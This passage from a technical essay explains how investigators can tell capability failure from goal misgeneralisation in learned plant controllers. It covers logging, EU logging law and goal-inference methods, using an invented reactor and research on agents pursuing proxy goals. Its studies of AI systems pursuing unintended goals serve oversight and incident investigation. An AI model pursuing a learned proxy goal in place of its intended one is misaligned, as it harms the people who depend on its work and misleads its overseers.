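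Some evidence from simulation suggests that one change can produce both kinds of failure. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It preferred the gem, which had the familiar colour but not the familiar shape, in 89% of 102 trials. In the same altered mazes, it occasionally got stuck in a corner.

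The five components don't cover every cause. The shield-collecting agent failed when the only change was a longer run. Its starting position, view, software and reward stayed the same, as did the rules of its world. Wibowo and colleagues would not call this a distribution shift, because they don't count new data from an unchanged process as one. An investigator who finds no changes to the plant therefore still can't rule out either a capability failure or goal misgeneralisation. The investigator also can't identify the change from the failure alone. Wibowo and colleagues leave the problem of working back from observed effects to an unknown cause for future research.

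### What earlier training leaves behind

Engineers may train a controller in stages, for example first in a plant simulator and then on plant data. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how staged training shapes an agent's goals, again in simulated mazes. Each agent learned to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents trained on one object only, and another 96 trained on one object and then a second. Further training runs with a distracting object in the maze brought the total to 298.

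The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, if either. They used 24 objects, including colours and shapes that no agent had trained to reach, and ran 100 episodes for each of the 276 possible pairs.

Nothing in training required the agents to make consistent choices in these mazes, but largely they did. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and modelled the chance of choosing object A over object B as

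1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. This is good evidence that agents can behave coherently far outside their training, which goal misgeneralisation requires. On average, though, the agents had little tendency to pursue most objects.

In Brown and Young's experiment, shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour, but this depended on the object. The agent trained on a red cross mostly pursued crosses, while the one trained on a red diamond mostly pursued red things. Langosco and colleagues found that colour had more influence than shape with the yellow gem, so neither result supports a general rule about which feature an agent will learn to pursue.

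Early goals also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross of a different colour still favoured blue objects and diamonds. When the two objects shared a feature, the earlier goal interfered with learning the later one. After an agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross, its preference for red grew, but it learned to value crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did.

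Brown and Young explain this with a simple model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training raises the target object's value to a fixed level and then stops, and more noticeable features get more of the increase. If red already supplies much of the value, the cross has less left to gain. When the researchers fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training, it predicted the choices of two-stage agents far better than guessing. A version that used only the last stage of training did clearly worse. But a version that used all the stages without their order did nearly as well as the full model, so the order of training seems to matter less than its content.

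The reactor could go wrong in the same way if the engineers first trained its controller in a simulator that supplied only the jacket reading, then added a core reading and continued training. Suppose the reward was correct and the 10 °C gap held throughout. The controller would enter the second stage already earning a perfect score by holding the jacket at 70 °C, so further training would not push it to use the core reading. Anyone who examined only the last stage would find a correct reward and a working core sensor, and could easily miss where the jacket goal came from.

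That is an extrapolation from mazes. Brown and Young used one type of network and one training algorithm, trained each agent once, and used at most two stages.

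## What plant logs show and what they hide

The same training and the same change in the plant can lead to either a capability failure or goal misgeneralisation, so an investigator has to tell the two apart by what the controller did during the incident. An ordinary historian stores the plant's measurements, but it may not store the readings the controller received or the commands it sent.

### The records a diagnosis needs

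The records in the table follow from the two definitions and from the other possible causes, such as sensor faults, an investigator has to rule out. They don't come from a published plant investigation. The last column uses the invented reactor.

| Record | Question it answers | In the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Exact inputs the controller received | What information did it act on? | Did the core reading of 88 °C reach it? |
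| Commands issued and commands applied | Did the plant do what the controller asked? | Does the measured coolant flow match the requested flow? |
| Controller version | Which policy was running? | Do the weights match the approved file? |
| Active setpoints and modes | What was the target, and which equipment was available? | Was the target 80 °C, and was the coolant loop in automatic? |
| Interlock and fallback events | Which controller was in charge at each moment? | When did the PID controller take over? |
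| Novelty scores | How unlike the training data were the inputs? | How unusual was a core at 88 °C with a jacket at 70 °C? |
| The critic's estimates | How much future reward did the critic predict? | Did the estimate fall as the core heated up? |
| An independent measure of the intended outcome | Did the plant achieve what the designers wanted? | What did a second core thermometer read, one that the controller doesn't use? |

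The controller's inputs need their own log because they can differ from what the historian holds. At the Darmstadt test plant, some inputs, such as market prices, come from outside data services rather than plant sensors. Lademann and colleagues report that the controller did not receive demand forecasts, the heat output of the boiler and generators, or gas and electricity consumption, although all were available. An investigator who assumed the controller could read every signal in the historian might mistake missing information for a wrong goal.

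Commands can change before they reach the equipment. The Darmstadt software includes a mask, a rule that removes certain actions from the controller's options, so that a generator runs for at least three hours once it has started. If the log shows only that the generator stayed on, a run forced by the mask looks like the policy's choice. A fuller log would also include the active mask and the action the policy would have chosen without it.

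A version number and a stored copy of the weights are enough to identify what was running if the policy is fixed, but not if the controller keeps learning. *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (Lemmel, Wendel Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested simulated robots whose controllers could adjust their weights after every step. To reconstruct one decision by such a controller, an investigator would need the weights from that moment. These controllers were also recurrent: they carried a memory of earlier readings from step to step, so the same readings could lead to different actions. The log therefore also needs either that memory or the complete inputs since the last restart.

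The critic's estimates take some interpretation. In the steady run the controller loses 64 points a step, and with a discount factor of 0.9 the future losses add up to

64 + 0.9 × 64 + 0.9² × 64 + … = 640.

If the critic predicts a loss near zero while the core is at 88 °C, its prediction is the same as for a plant on target, as expected if training had tied value to the jacket temperature. An estimate near −640 would mean that the critic had learned to penalise a hot core but the policy did not act on that penalty. Neither estimate is conclusive, because the critic never trained on this pair of temperatures and may be extrapolating badly.

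### Patterns and their innocent explanations

Some patterns in these records favour one diagnosis over the other, but each has at least one other explanation.

| Pattern | Diagnosis it favours | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Commands swing, or stay at a limit | Capability failure | The controller is switching equipment competently, or the equipment has no capacity left |
| An error persists and nothing corrects it | Capability failure | A mask or fault blocked the correction, or the process is slow to respond |
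| Redundant models disagree | Capability failure | Each model competently pursues a different goal |
| The controller corrects disturbances around the wrong variable | Goal misgeneralisation | The output is stuck, a local loop is making the corrections, or staff entered the wrong setpoint |

At the Darmstadt plant, the learned controller kept a heat storage tank permanently active and frequently switched it between charging and discharging. Lademann and colleagues found that this helped keep the plant stable, because the active tank increased the amount of heat the system could absorb before its temperature changed. On a chart, however, the switching could easily look like a malfunction. They also found that one of the two generators never ran, which might suggest a stuck output.

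Both habits had already appeared in simulation, so the move from simulator to plant did not create them. The researchers attribute them mainly to the missing forecasts, the weighting of the reward and the low value it gave to distant savings. Comparing an incident with the controller's normal behaviour is therefore a useful early check. A pattern that predates the shift may still be undesirable, but it is poor evidence that the shift caused a failure.

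Commands at a limit are also ambiguous, because full coolant flow can be the correct response, as with the reactor's hottest recipe. The investigator needs to know what the equipment could have achieved before treating a saturated command as a mistake.

Investigators also need to check the timing of an apparently uncorrected error. The Darmstadt controller's command stays constant for the three minutes between decisions, so three identical values logged at one-minute intervals reflect a single decision. In the reactor, the controller may have promptly commanded more coolant while the core took several minutes to respond.

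Lemmel and colleagues' experiments bear most directly on the pattern of disagreement among redundant models. Their controllers were ensembles, groups of networks that jointly choose each action. When the researchers shifted a single joint-angle reading on a simulated walking robot by 0.1, the robot could no longer walk. In some ensembles, each network received a different random selection of the readings, so the faulty reading reached only some of the networks. The method relies on the affected networks outputting higher uncertainty than the others. When the networks in these ensembles continued learning from the group's consensus, the robot recovered most of its performance, but it did not recover with an ensemble in which every network received every reading.

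This suggests that investigators can learn more from disagreement between models when the models have different inputs. Models with the same inputs can share the same error, so their agreement would not rule out a capability failure. The evidence is indirect because the published results measure how well the robots moved, not how much the networks disagreed.

Models can also disagree when all of them are competent. Suppose one version of the two-weight reactor controller puts all its weight on the core temperature, another puts it all on the jacket temperature, and a third divides it equally. With the core at 88 °C and the jacket at 70 °C, the core-based version would increase coolant flow by 16 litres per minute, the equal split would increase it by 8, and the jacket-based version would leave it unchanged. Each version is steering smoothly towards a temperature that would have been right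 in training. They disagree because training left the choice of weights open, so their disagreement doesn't show that any of them has become incompetent.

The best evidence for a wrong goal is a controller that keeps correcting disturbances to bring the wrong variable back to its training value. A flat line is much weaker evidence, because a stuck output also produces one in steady conditions. A stuck output and a wrong goal look different only when something disturbs the plant. Suppose the cooling water warms from 30 °C to 34 °C during the steady run, and the heat removed is proportional to the flow and to the temperature difference between jacket and water.

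| | Coolant flow | Jacket | Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the water warms | Steady | 70 °C | 88 °C |
| Afterwards, if the output is stuck | Unchanged | 74 °C | 92 °C |
| Afterwards, if the controller holds the jacket at 70 °C | Rises by about 11% | 70 °C | 88 °C |

Before the water warms, the records fit both explanations. Afterwards, the extra 11% of flow is evidence of active control, and the value the jacket returns to suggests the goal. An investigator should therefore look for times when feed rate, water temperature or demand changed, even if the alarm was not sounding then. The investigator can calculate how strongly such a record favours one goal over another, but a record without a disturbance provides little data for that calculation.

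### How local loops mask the supervisory policy

The water-temperature comparison works because the reactor controller sets the coolant flow itself. If it instead set a target for the jacket temperature and left the flow to a local loop, its target could freeze at 70 °C. When the water warmed, the local loop would raise the flow by 11% to hold the jacket at 70 °C. The plant's measurements would then match those of a controller pursuing the wrong goal, even though the learned controller had not changed its target.

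A log of the learned controller's own commands would not fully resolve this case. It would show a constant command of 70 °C, which a working controller would also send if its goal were to keep the jacket at that temperature. The investigator would have to find out, probably in a later test, whether the command ever changes.

The local loops at Darmstadt likewise help keep the temperature steady, so a smooth temperature record is weak evidence by itself about the learned policy. An investigator could also wrongly blame the policy for a swinging valve, because a badly tuned local loop can make a valve swing while the supervisory command stays steady.

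### How fallback control cuts the record short

A fallback controller can cut the episode short, and it can also create misleading behaviour. Suppose the reactor's fallback took over when the core passed 85 °C and, like the one at Darmstadt, handed control back automatically, in this case at 82 °C. The learned controller would hold the jacket at 70 °C and let the core heat up, and the fallback would then cool the core and hand control back. The core would swing between 82 and 85 °C for as long as the recipe ran.

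Both controllers are competent, but they take turns pursuing different targets, which looks like a capability failure on a temperature chart. A time-stamped list of handovers would make the cause immediately clear.

Performance scores can mix the controllers in the same way. Lademann and colleagues kept scoring their real-world runs through fallback interventions, because the learned controller resumes afterwards. That is a sensible way to judge the whole installation, but an investigator needs separate scores for the periods when each controller was in control.

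Engineers can recover some of the lost evidence if they keep the learned controller calculating commands after the handover, without applying them to the plant. Once the fallback has brought the core to 80 °C and the jacket to 62 °C, the two-weight controller that relies only on the jacket would command a coolant cut of 16 litres per minute at every step. The version that relies only on the core would command no change. Recording these unused commands is easy and poses no risk to the plant. But because they are never applied, they can't show whether the controller would have kept the plant stable.

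### How the historian smooths the evidence

Data historians can save space by storing averages, sampling at long intervals, or ignoring changes below a threshold. Each method can erase a pattern that matters for the diagnosis.

Suppose the coolant flow in the swinging run completes one full swing every five minutes. If the historian stores 15-minute averages, each average covers three swings, and the flow looks constant. Samples taken every five minutes would also look constant, because each would fall at the same point in the swing. Either record of a badly unstable controller could then resemble the record of the steady run.

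Averaging also distorts any attempt to rescore the incident. The swinging run loses about 21 points a step, but its average core temperature is 81.5 °C, and the penalty for that is only

(81.5 − 80)² = 2.25.

An investigator who calculated the reward from averages would miss nearly 90% of the loss. The steady run would still score 64, because averaging a constant temperature doesn't change it.

Averages are even more misleading for commands that are codes. The Darmstadt controller uses 0 to discharge the storage tank, 1 to leave it idle and 2 to charge it. If a historian averaged a period split equally between charging and discharging, it would store a 1, and the tank would appear to have been idle.

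A change threshold can make the output of a controller that is working well look stuck. If the historian does not record changes smaller than 1 °C and the controller keeps the jacket within half a degree of 70 °C, the stored line is flat. Mismatched clocks can also make events appear in the wrong order. If the controller's clock runs two minutes behind the historian's, a correction can appear to come before the disturbance that caused it.

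The remedy is to log the controller's inputs and commands once per decision, unaveraged and on the same clock as the plant data. This produces little data for a supervisory controller, since one decision every three minutes comes to 480 records a day. A learned controller that acts many times a second would need more storage, so its owner might keep full detail only for the period around an alarm.

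### What carries over from a framework for AI agents

The fullest published proposal for this kind of record-keeping is *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025). It covers agents built on language models, which browse websites, write software or make purchases, rather than industrial controllers. The paper sorts the causes of incidents into system factors (how developers built and trained the agent), contextual factors (the task, tools and information it had) and cognitive errors (visible flaws in how it observed, understood, decided or acted). It then lists the information needed to test each cause, in three categories.

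| Category | For a language-model agent | For a learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Prompts, outside information, written reasoning, actions, timestamps | Sensor readings, commands and timestamps; no prompts or written reasoning |
| System documentation and access | Version, training details, change logs, runtime settings, access to the model | The same, plus the reward formula and the plant simulator used in training |
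| Tool information | State, errors and limits of browsers and other software | State, faults and limits of sensors, valves and local loops |

Most of the framework therefore transfers. It advises logging the inputs and outputs of every component, not just the AI model, and recording a tool's state before, during and after use. Both practices suit a plant where a mask, a local loop and a fallback may all alter what happens. Change logs would help with the jacket goal that a controller picked up in an early training stage, if they cover that stage.

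The main thing missing from plant logs is the agent's written reasoning, because a reactor controller outputs only a number. Ezell and colleagues list such reasoning as useful for identifying all three kinds of cause, since it may contain a false assumption or state an undesirable plan. The critic's estimates are perhaps the nearest substitute, but they indicate only how good a situation is supposed to be, not what is good about it. Ezell and colleagues also caution that written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action, so its absence matters less than it otherwise would.

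The framework also wasn't designed to separate capability failure from goal misgeneralisation. Its cognitive errors include both performing a task inadequately and performing an unintended one. One entry in its list of training causes covers both failing to learn the intended goal and failing to learn a capability. An investigator could classify the reactor's steady run as an error of observation (the controller overlooked the core reading), understanding (it assumed a 10 °C gap) or decision-making (it chose the wrong target), and the commands would be identical in each case. The framework is useful for deciding what evidence to collect, but investigators need the narrower definitions to make the diagnosis.

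Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers store complete logs for a default period, extend it if an investigation begins, and keep logs longer where incidents would be more likely or more severe. They illustrate the proposal with a security flaw in Microsoft's office assistant and present no trial of it in a plant. The advice seems sound for plants, where a quality problem may become apparent only weeks after the batch.

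### Logging duties in EU law

European law, chiefly the EU AI Act, will require some of these records, but as of October 2026 the main duties do not yet apply. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, high-risk AI systems must be technically able to record events automatically over their lifetime. These events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after its sale, or monitoring its operation. The article prescribes specific fields only for certain biometric systems, not for industrial controllers.

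The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments that entered into force in July 2026, postponed the duty. The duty will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I.

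Many learned controllers may fall outside the rule. The amendments exclude AI systems from the definition of a safety component if they are used solely for purposes such as performance optimisation or automation that are unrelated to safety. But a system whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts, even if its purpose is to save energy. A controller that chooses the cheapest hour to charge a heat store might be excluded, but the case for excluding one that cools a reactor is much weaker. To fall under the rule, a safety component must also belong to a use or product that the annexes cover.

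The Act also leaves out high-risk systems that enter service before the relevant date, unless their design later changes significantly. A controller installed in 2026 could therefore run for years without a logging duty under the Act. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

Machinery is covered by a separate law, the EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027 (EUROGIP, *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, 2026). The July amendments exempted machinery from direct application of the AI Act's technical requirements and instructed the European Commission to write equivalent ones into the Machinery Regulation. These must reflect the Act's rules on creating and keeping logs and must apply by 2 August 2028, but their exact content is still unknown.

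The Machinery Regulation already imposes narrower logging duties. Its Annex III requires a log of interventions and of safety software versions, kept for five years after each upload. For control systems with self-evolving behaviour, it also requires data on safety-related decisions, kept for one year. A policy that stops learning before it enters service may not count as self-evolving. Both records exist only to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request, so a plant's investigators can't rely on the Regulation to obtain them.

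The Regulation's documentation rules could help show what training covered. In the version on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, if sensor data control the safety-related operations of autonomous or sensor-fed machinery, manufacturers must describe, where appropriate, the system's capabilities and limitations and how they developed and tested it. Authorities can also request the source code or programming logic of safety-related software, but a neural network's code would reveal little without the weights.

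The AI Act's wording is general enough for engineers to read it broadly. A guide by the aai-institute, *Record-Keeping*, connects Article 12 with logs of each decision, versioned datasets and records that trace a model back to its training data. These would cover several rows of the list of records. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that logging inputs, outputs, versions and errors is not enough where people and AI share the work, because failures often arise from unclear roles and handovers. This gives plants a reason to record when and why an operator took over.

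Neither Article 12 nor the Machinery Regulation's logging clauses mention the critic's estimates, the commands that a mask or fallback blocked, or an independent measure of the intended outcome. A plant owner who wants those records is better off specifying them when ordering the controller, because the logging is difficult to add after an incident, and data that was not recorded during the incident cannot be recovered.

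## Inferring the pursued goal from recorded actions

If a log holds the controller's inputs and commands for every decision, an investigator can work out what a controller with each candidate goal would have done at each step, then calculate which goal best predicts the recorded commands. This is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning. The methods below come from theory, small simulations and work on language models. None of the studies used plant data, and the reactor logs are invented.

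### Agents and devices

Inverse reinforcement learning on its own will find a best-fitting goal even for a controller that has none. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, therefore added a competitor. They compare how well goal-seeking policies (agents) and mechanical rules (devices) predict the same actions. Each side is a mixture, a weighted average over its members:

P(actions | device) = Σ w(d) × P(actions | d), summed over the rules d

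P(actions | agent) = Σ w(g) × P(actions | g), summed over the goals g

All these probabilities take the controller's inputs as given. The weights w are priors, which express how plausible each rule or goal was before anyone saw the log, and they add up to 1 on each side. If agent and device start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | actions) = P(actions | agent) / [P(actions | agent) + P(actions | device)].

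The model allows for imperfect agents: an agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. Orseau and colleagues average over error rates ε from 0 to 1.

The researchers tested the method in a small simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons, where they steered a triangle along various paths. The candidate goals were the four balloons, and the candidate devices chose each move from the previous move and the type of cell ahead. When the triangle ran in circles or turned at each wall, the calculation classified it as a device with near certainty. It classified the triangle as an agent when it went straight to a balloon, and also when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. For 100 random moves, neither the agent nor the device hypotheses predicted the moves well, and the probability of a device was 92%.

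The wall-following triangle shows that "device" does not mean "incompetent", because its rule worked perfectly well. The distinction between device and agent is especially hard to draw for a thermostat. Orseau and colleagues, following Dennett, note that "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the target" are about equally simple descriptions of it. Similarly, the mechanical rule "raise the coolant flow whenever the jacket is above 70 °C" would predict a reactor controller's actions as well as the goal of holding the jacket at 70 °C. If the investigator listed that rule among the devices, the probability that the controller is an agent could fall to about one half, even though it would still be regulating the wrong temperature. In a plant, it therefore makes sense to count any rule that regulates a variable as a goal, and to list as devices only rules that regulate nothing.

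Langosco and colleagues used this method to check their definition in a maze. They scripted the paths through a 20 × 20 grid instead of training controllers, so the result tests the formula rather than a learned policy. The misgeneralising path had a log-likelihood (the logarithm of its probability, with values closer to zero meaning a better prediction) of −14.1 under the agent mixture and −30 under the device mixture, which gave a probability of 0.9999 that it came from an agent. The path imitating a capability failure moved at random unless it happened to cross its memorised route. Its log-likelihood was about −72 under the agent mixture and −69 under the device mixture, which gave a probability of 0.0674 that it came from an agent.

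The second verdict is much less secure than the first, with odds of about 14 to 1, because random movement is hard to predict under either side of the comparison. A path that always reached the correct goal also scored 0.9999, so the investigator still needs the reward to tell whether the pursued goal was correct.

### Twenty decisions in the reactor

Suppose the controller can raise, hold or lower the coolant flow at each step, and the log covers 20 decisions from the steady run. The controller raises the flow six times and then holds it for 14 steps. The core is above 80 °C throughout, so the goal of holding the core at 80 °C predicts a raise at every step, which matches six of the 20 decisions. The jacket is above 70 °C for only the first eight steps, so the jacket goal predicts eight raises followed by 12 holds, which matches 18.

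Let each goal give its predicted action a probability of 0.9 and each of the other two 0.05. The simplest mechanical rule gives every action one third. The log-likelihoods are then

jacket goal: 18 ln 0.9 + 2 ln 0.05 ≈ −7.9

core goal: 6 ln 0.9 + 14 ln 0.05 ≈ −42.6

mechanical rule: 20 ln (1/3) ≈ −22.0

The jacket goal's log-likelihood is 14.1 higher than the rule's, giving odds of e^14.1, or about 1.3 million to 1. If the agent hypothesis's prior probability is split equally between the two goals, the odds in favour of an agent are half that.

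In an erratic log from the swinging run, the jacket goal predicts only 8 of the 20 actions and the core goal predicts 7. The jacket goal's log-likelihood falls to −36.8 and the core goal's to −39.7. The rule's log-likelihood stays at −22.0, so the rule fits this log best.

Most of the margin in the erratic log, odds of more than two million to 1, comes from assuming that any agent gets 90% of its actions right. If the investigator averages over all error rates, as Orseau and colleagues did, the jacket goal scores −23.1 on the erratic log and the odds in favour of the rule fall to about 3 to 1. On the steady log, the same averaging gives the jacket goal −9.7, and the odds in its favour are still about 220,000 to 1. So the method can give strong evidence for a goal, but its evidence against one may be weak. This weakness matters less than it seems, because a controller that matches its supposed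 goal in only 8 of 20 actions is incompetent even if it has that goal.

### How a better mechanical rule changes the verdict

Choosing randomly among three actions is a poor model of a faulty controller, because many faulty controllers keep repeating their last action. A fairer comparison is a rule that assigns probability 0.9 to repeating the last action and 0.05 to each of the other two. For the first action in the log, the rule assigns one third to each action. The table adds this rule and a third log, in which the cooling water repeatedly warms and cools.

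| Hypothesis | Steady log | Erratic log | Steady run with changing water temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the jacket at 70 °C | −7.9 | −36.8 | −7.9 |
| Hold the core at 80 °C | −42.6 | −39.7 | −42.6 |
| Any action, equally likely | −22.0 | −22.0 | −22.0 |
| Repeat the last action | −6.0 | −14.7 | −32.0 |

In the steady log, 18 of the 19 later actions repeat the one before, and the repetition rule is favoured over the jacket goal by about 7 to 1. The verdict has changed only because the list of explanations has grown, but the new verdict is reasonable, since an output that stuck after six steps would also have produced this log. The erratic log contains long runs of raising and lowering as the valve swings, so repetition predicts 15 of its 19 later actions, which strengthens the case for a capability failure.

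The third log can rule out a stuck output, because the controller has to raise and lower the flow to keep the jacket at 70 °C. Its actions match the jacket goal's predictions in 18 of 20 steps, but only 9 of the 19 actions after the first repeat the previous one. The odds now favour the jacket goal over repetition by about 30 billion to 1.

Such enormous odds are reliable only if each entry is a separate decision and one of the listed hypotheses is roughly right. If the data historian stored each command three times, counting every copy would cube the odds without adding evidence. An investigator should include the most plausible faults among the hypotheses before calculating the odds, and treat the result as a ranking of those hypotheses.

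### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a graded score, maximum-entropy goal-directedness, in place of a choice between two categories. It measures how much better a goal predicts the actions than uniformly random choice does. For every level of success at the goal, they take the policy that achieves it while being as random as possible otherwise, so that the prediction assumes nothing beyond the goal. For a single decision, this policy chooses each action with probability proportional to

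e^(β × expected reward of the action).

With β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the policy almost always picks the best one. The score uses whichever β predicts best:

goal-directedness = expected sum of [ln P(action taken) − ln (1 / number of actions)].

In one example, a mouse can go left or right and moves towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting policy also does so 80% of the time, and its average log-likelihood is −0.50. A coin flip would score −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference between the two scores, 0.19, out of a maximum of 0.69 for a mouse that always goes to the cheese.

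The reactor calculation treats each decision separately and assumes that the two actions a goal doesn't predict are equally bad. On the steady log, the best-fitting policy for the jacket goal takes the predicted action 90% of the time, and the goal scores 14.1 out of a possible 22.0. The jacket goal scores 0.2 on the erratic log, and the core goal scores about 0.05 on the steady log. Fitting β to 20 random actions would raise the score by about 0.5 on average, so neither of these small scores is evidence of a goal.

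This removes the need to guess a controller's reliability in advance. Doubling the reward doesn't change the score, and the score is zero for any variable the controller can't affect, such as the weather. When the goal is unknown, an investigator can choose a variable, such as the jacket temperature, and search for the goal involving that variable that best predicts the recorded actions.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the score in a simulated grid with a cliff and wind. The score fell towards zero as they made the policy more random. It also fell when they enlarged the target area, because more policies could then reach the target and success was weaker evidence of aiming for it. Similarly, keeping the core below 200 °C is poor evidence that a reactor controller has that goal, because most controllers would do it.

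The score compares behaviour only with random choice, which is an important gap for incident work. A stuck output in the steady log would score the same 14.1, because the score does not account for repetition. Calculating it also requires running other policies in the same environment, which for a plant means a simulator that reproduces the conditions of the incident. MacDermott and colleagues say that recorded observations alone are not enough.

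Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, propose a measure that needs less computation. They train a classifier to estimate how much more likely a policy is to come from optimising a randomly chosen reward than from random selection. This indicates whether a policy looks goal-directed but doesn't identify the goal, so an investigator could not use it to determine whether the reactor controller was regulating the jacket or the core.

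### Goals that no log can separate

Two goals that predict the same actions have the same likelihood, however long the log. The jacket and core goals predicted the same actions before the new recipe, so a year of records from that period does not change the odds between them. After the shift, each time the two goals predict different actions and the controller does what the jacket goal predicts, the odds in favour of the jacket goal rise by a factor of 0.9/0.05, or 18. From even odds, two such decisions give 324 to 1.

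Under the new recipe, "hold the jacket at 70 °C" and "hold the core at 88 °C" also predict the same actions while the gap between core and jacket stays at 18 °C. The controller is unlikely to have learned the second goal, because pursuing it in training would have incurred a penalty of 64 points per step. If the controller accepts setpoints, investigators need the setpoint log to tell whether an operator entered 88 °C by mistake.

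Langosco and colleagues connect goal misgeneralisation to a distinction from earlier work on inverse reinforcement learning between two kinds of ambiguity about a system's goal. Some ambiguity is harmless, because changes such as doubling every reward don't affect any decision. Ambiguity is a problem when the possible goals would lead to different behaviour in situations where nobody has observed the system. More records of the same kind can't resolve this ambiguity, but a new experiment in which the goals would lead to different behaviour can.

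Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove how far this problem extends. They assume that an AI acts on an internal model of the world that correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in training. In one example, the AI chooses between two treatments for a disease that blood pressure also affects. They construct two internal models that both match everything an observer could record. If a second drug then holds the patients' blood pressure at a set level, the two models favour opposite treatments, so the observer cannot tell which one the AI will choose.

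Observing the AI in several different environments narrows down the goals it might be pursuing. But if the AI has learned a proxy goal, and the observer assumes nothing about how that goal relates to the measured reward, earlier behaviour places no limit on what the AI will prefer after a shift. A forecast for the reactor therefore depends on an explicit assumption, such as "the AI regulates the jacket", which the observer cannot infer from the pre-shift log.

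A sound controller can also appear to pursue an intermediate quantity. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if such a quantity accounts for all the statistical dependence between the actions and the target, the actions appear at least as goal-directed towards it as towards the target. A controller that regulates temperature only to achieve the right product quality could therefore score at least as highly for temperature as for quality. A high score for a proxy is evidence of a wrong goal only if the log covers conditions in which the proxy and the target diverged.

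An investigator cannot tell a wrong goal from a wrong belief from the log alone if both lead to the same commands. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) supplements behavioural tests by examining an agent's internal representations, so that its actions can be compared with what it apparently believed. The paper studies language models, and applying its approach to a plant controller would require access to the controller's weights as well as its log.

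### Priors, missing goals and computing time

Reasonable priors make little difference when the odds are a million to 1, but they matter a great deal in closer cases. The steady log favoured the repetition rule over the jacket goal by about 7 to 1. If the investigator had already judged the jacket goal ten times as plausible as a stuck output, perhaps because the output had passed a recent check, the final odds would be 1.5 to 1 for the jacket goal. Two careful investigators could therefore reach opposite conclusions from this log, so an incident report should state the priors alongside the result.

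A long list of candidates also reduces the prior weight of each one. If the jacket goal is one of 200 equally plausible goals, its prior weight is 1/200, which lowers its log contribution to the agent mixture by ln 200, or 5.3. On the steady log it would still beat random choice by about 6,500 to 1. This penalty guards against searching through hundreds of goals and reporting the best fit as if it had been the only candidate.

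Leaving out a goal can cause a larger error. In one of Orseau and colleagues' paths, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. Agents with a single fixed goal scored −92.1, much worse than the device mixture's −64.5, but agents that could switch goals scored far better than both, at −30.3. A batch controller that heats, holds and then cools a vessel could likewise look aimless if every candidate goal had one fixed target.

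The number of candidate goals grows quickly with the number of variables in each goal. With ten measured variables and 20 possible targets for each, there are 200 goals about one variable, 18,000 about a pair and 960,000 about three. For each goal, the investigator must solve a planning problem to find the best action at every step. Langosco and colleagues mention that training a controller on each candidate reward and recording what it does would be a more realistic way to predict the actions, but they call this intractable in practice. A plant investigation can avoid most of the work by starting with a short list of quantities that correlated with the reward in training.

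Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that there is a more basic problem than computing time. Goals can be described in more or less detail, and an investigator cannot tell from a log which level of detail is right. The steady run fits "hold the jacket at 70 °C", but also "hold it between 69 and 71 °C" and "hold it at 70 °C without wearing out the valve". They also point out that behavioural measures can fail to distinguish a missing goal from a missing opportunity to pursue it. If a maze contains no cheese, every path is equally good for a mouse that wants cheese, so random wandering counts as optimal. The same difficulty arises in a plant once the fallback controller has taken over, because the learned controller's commands no longer affect any temperature. An investigator can score those commands only by the effect they would have had if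 applied.

Inferring goals is harder still when several agents interact, because each one's best action depends on what the others do. Rajcic and Søgaard show that the calculation can grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions, which would be a concern for two learned controllers sharing a cooling-water supply.

They conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective property and that a measurement shows only how well a formal model fits a system. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) takes the related position that there are generally many ways to interpret a system as an agent, and that it may be impossible in principle to tell agents from non-agents by their behaviour. The thermostat supports this view, but an investigation only needs a goal that predicts the controller's actions much better than the listed faults do.

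### Evidence from one recorded accident

Another approach starts from a single accident. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023) takes the recorded sequence of events leading to a bad outcome, such as a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian, and looks for evidence that the car's policy was acting intentionally towards it. A later thesis, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), describes the two quantities involved. Agency is the difference between the highest and lowest probability of the outcome that any policy could achieve from that situation. The intention quotient locates the actual policy between those extremes:

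(actual probability − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

A quotient near 1 is evidence of intention if agency is high enough that the controller could have affected the outcome. Calculating the quotient requires the policy and a probabilistic model of the environment, so a plant would have to keep the controller's weights and a good simulator.

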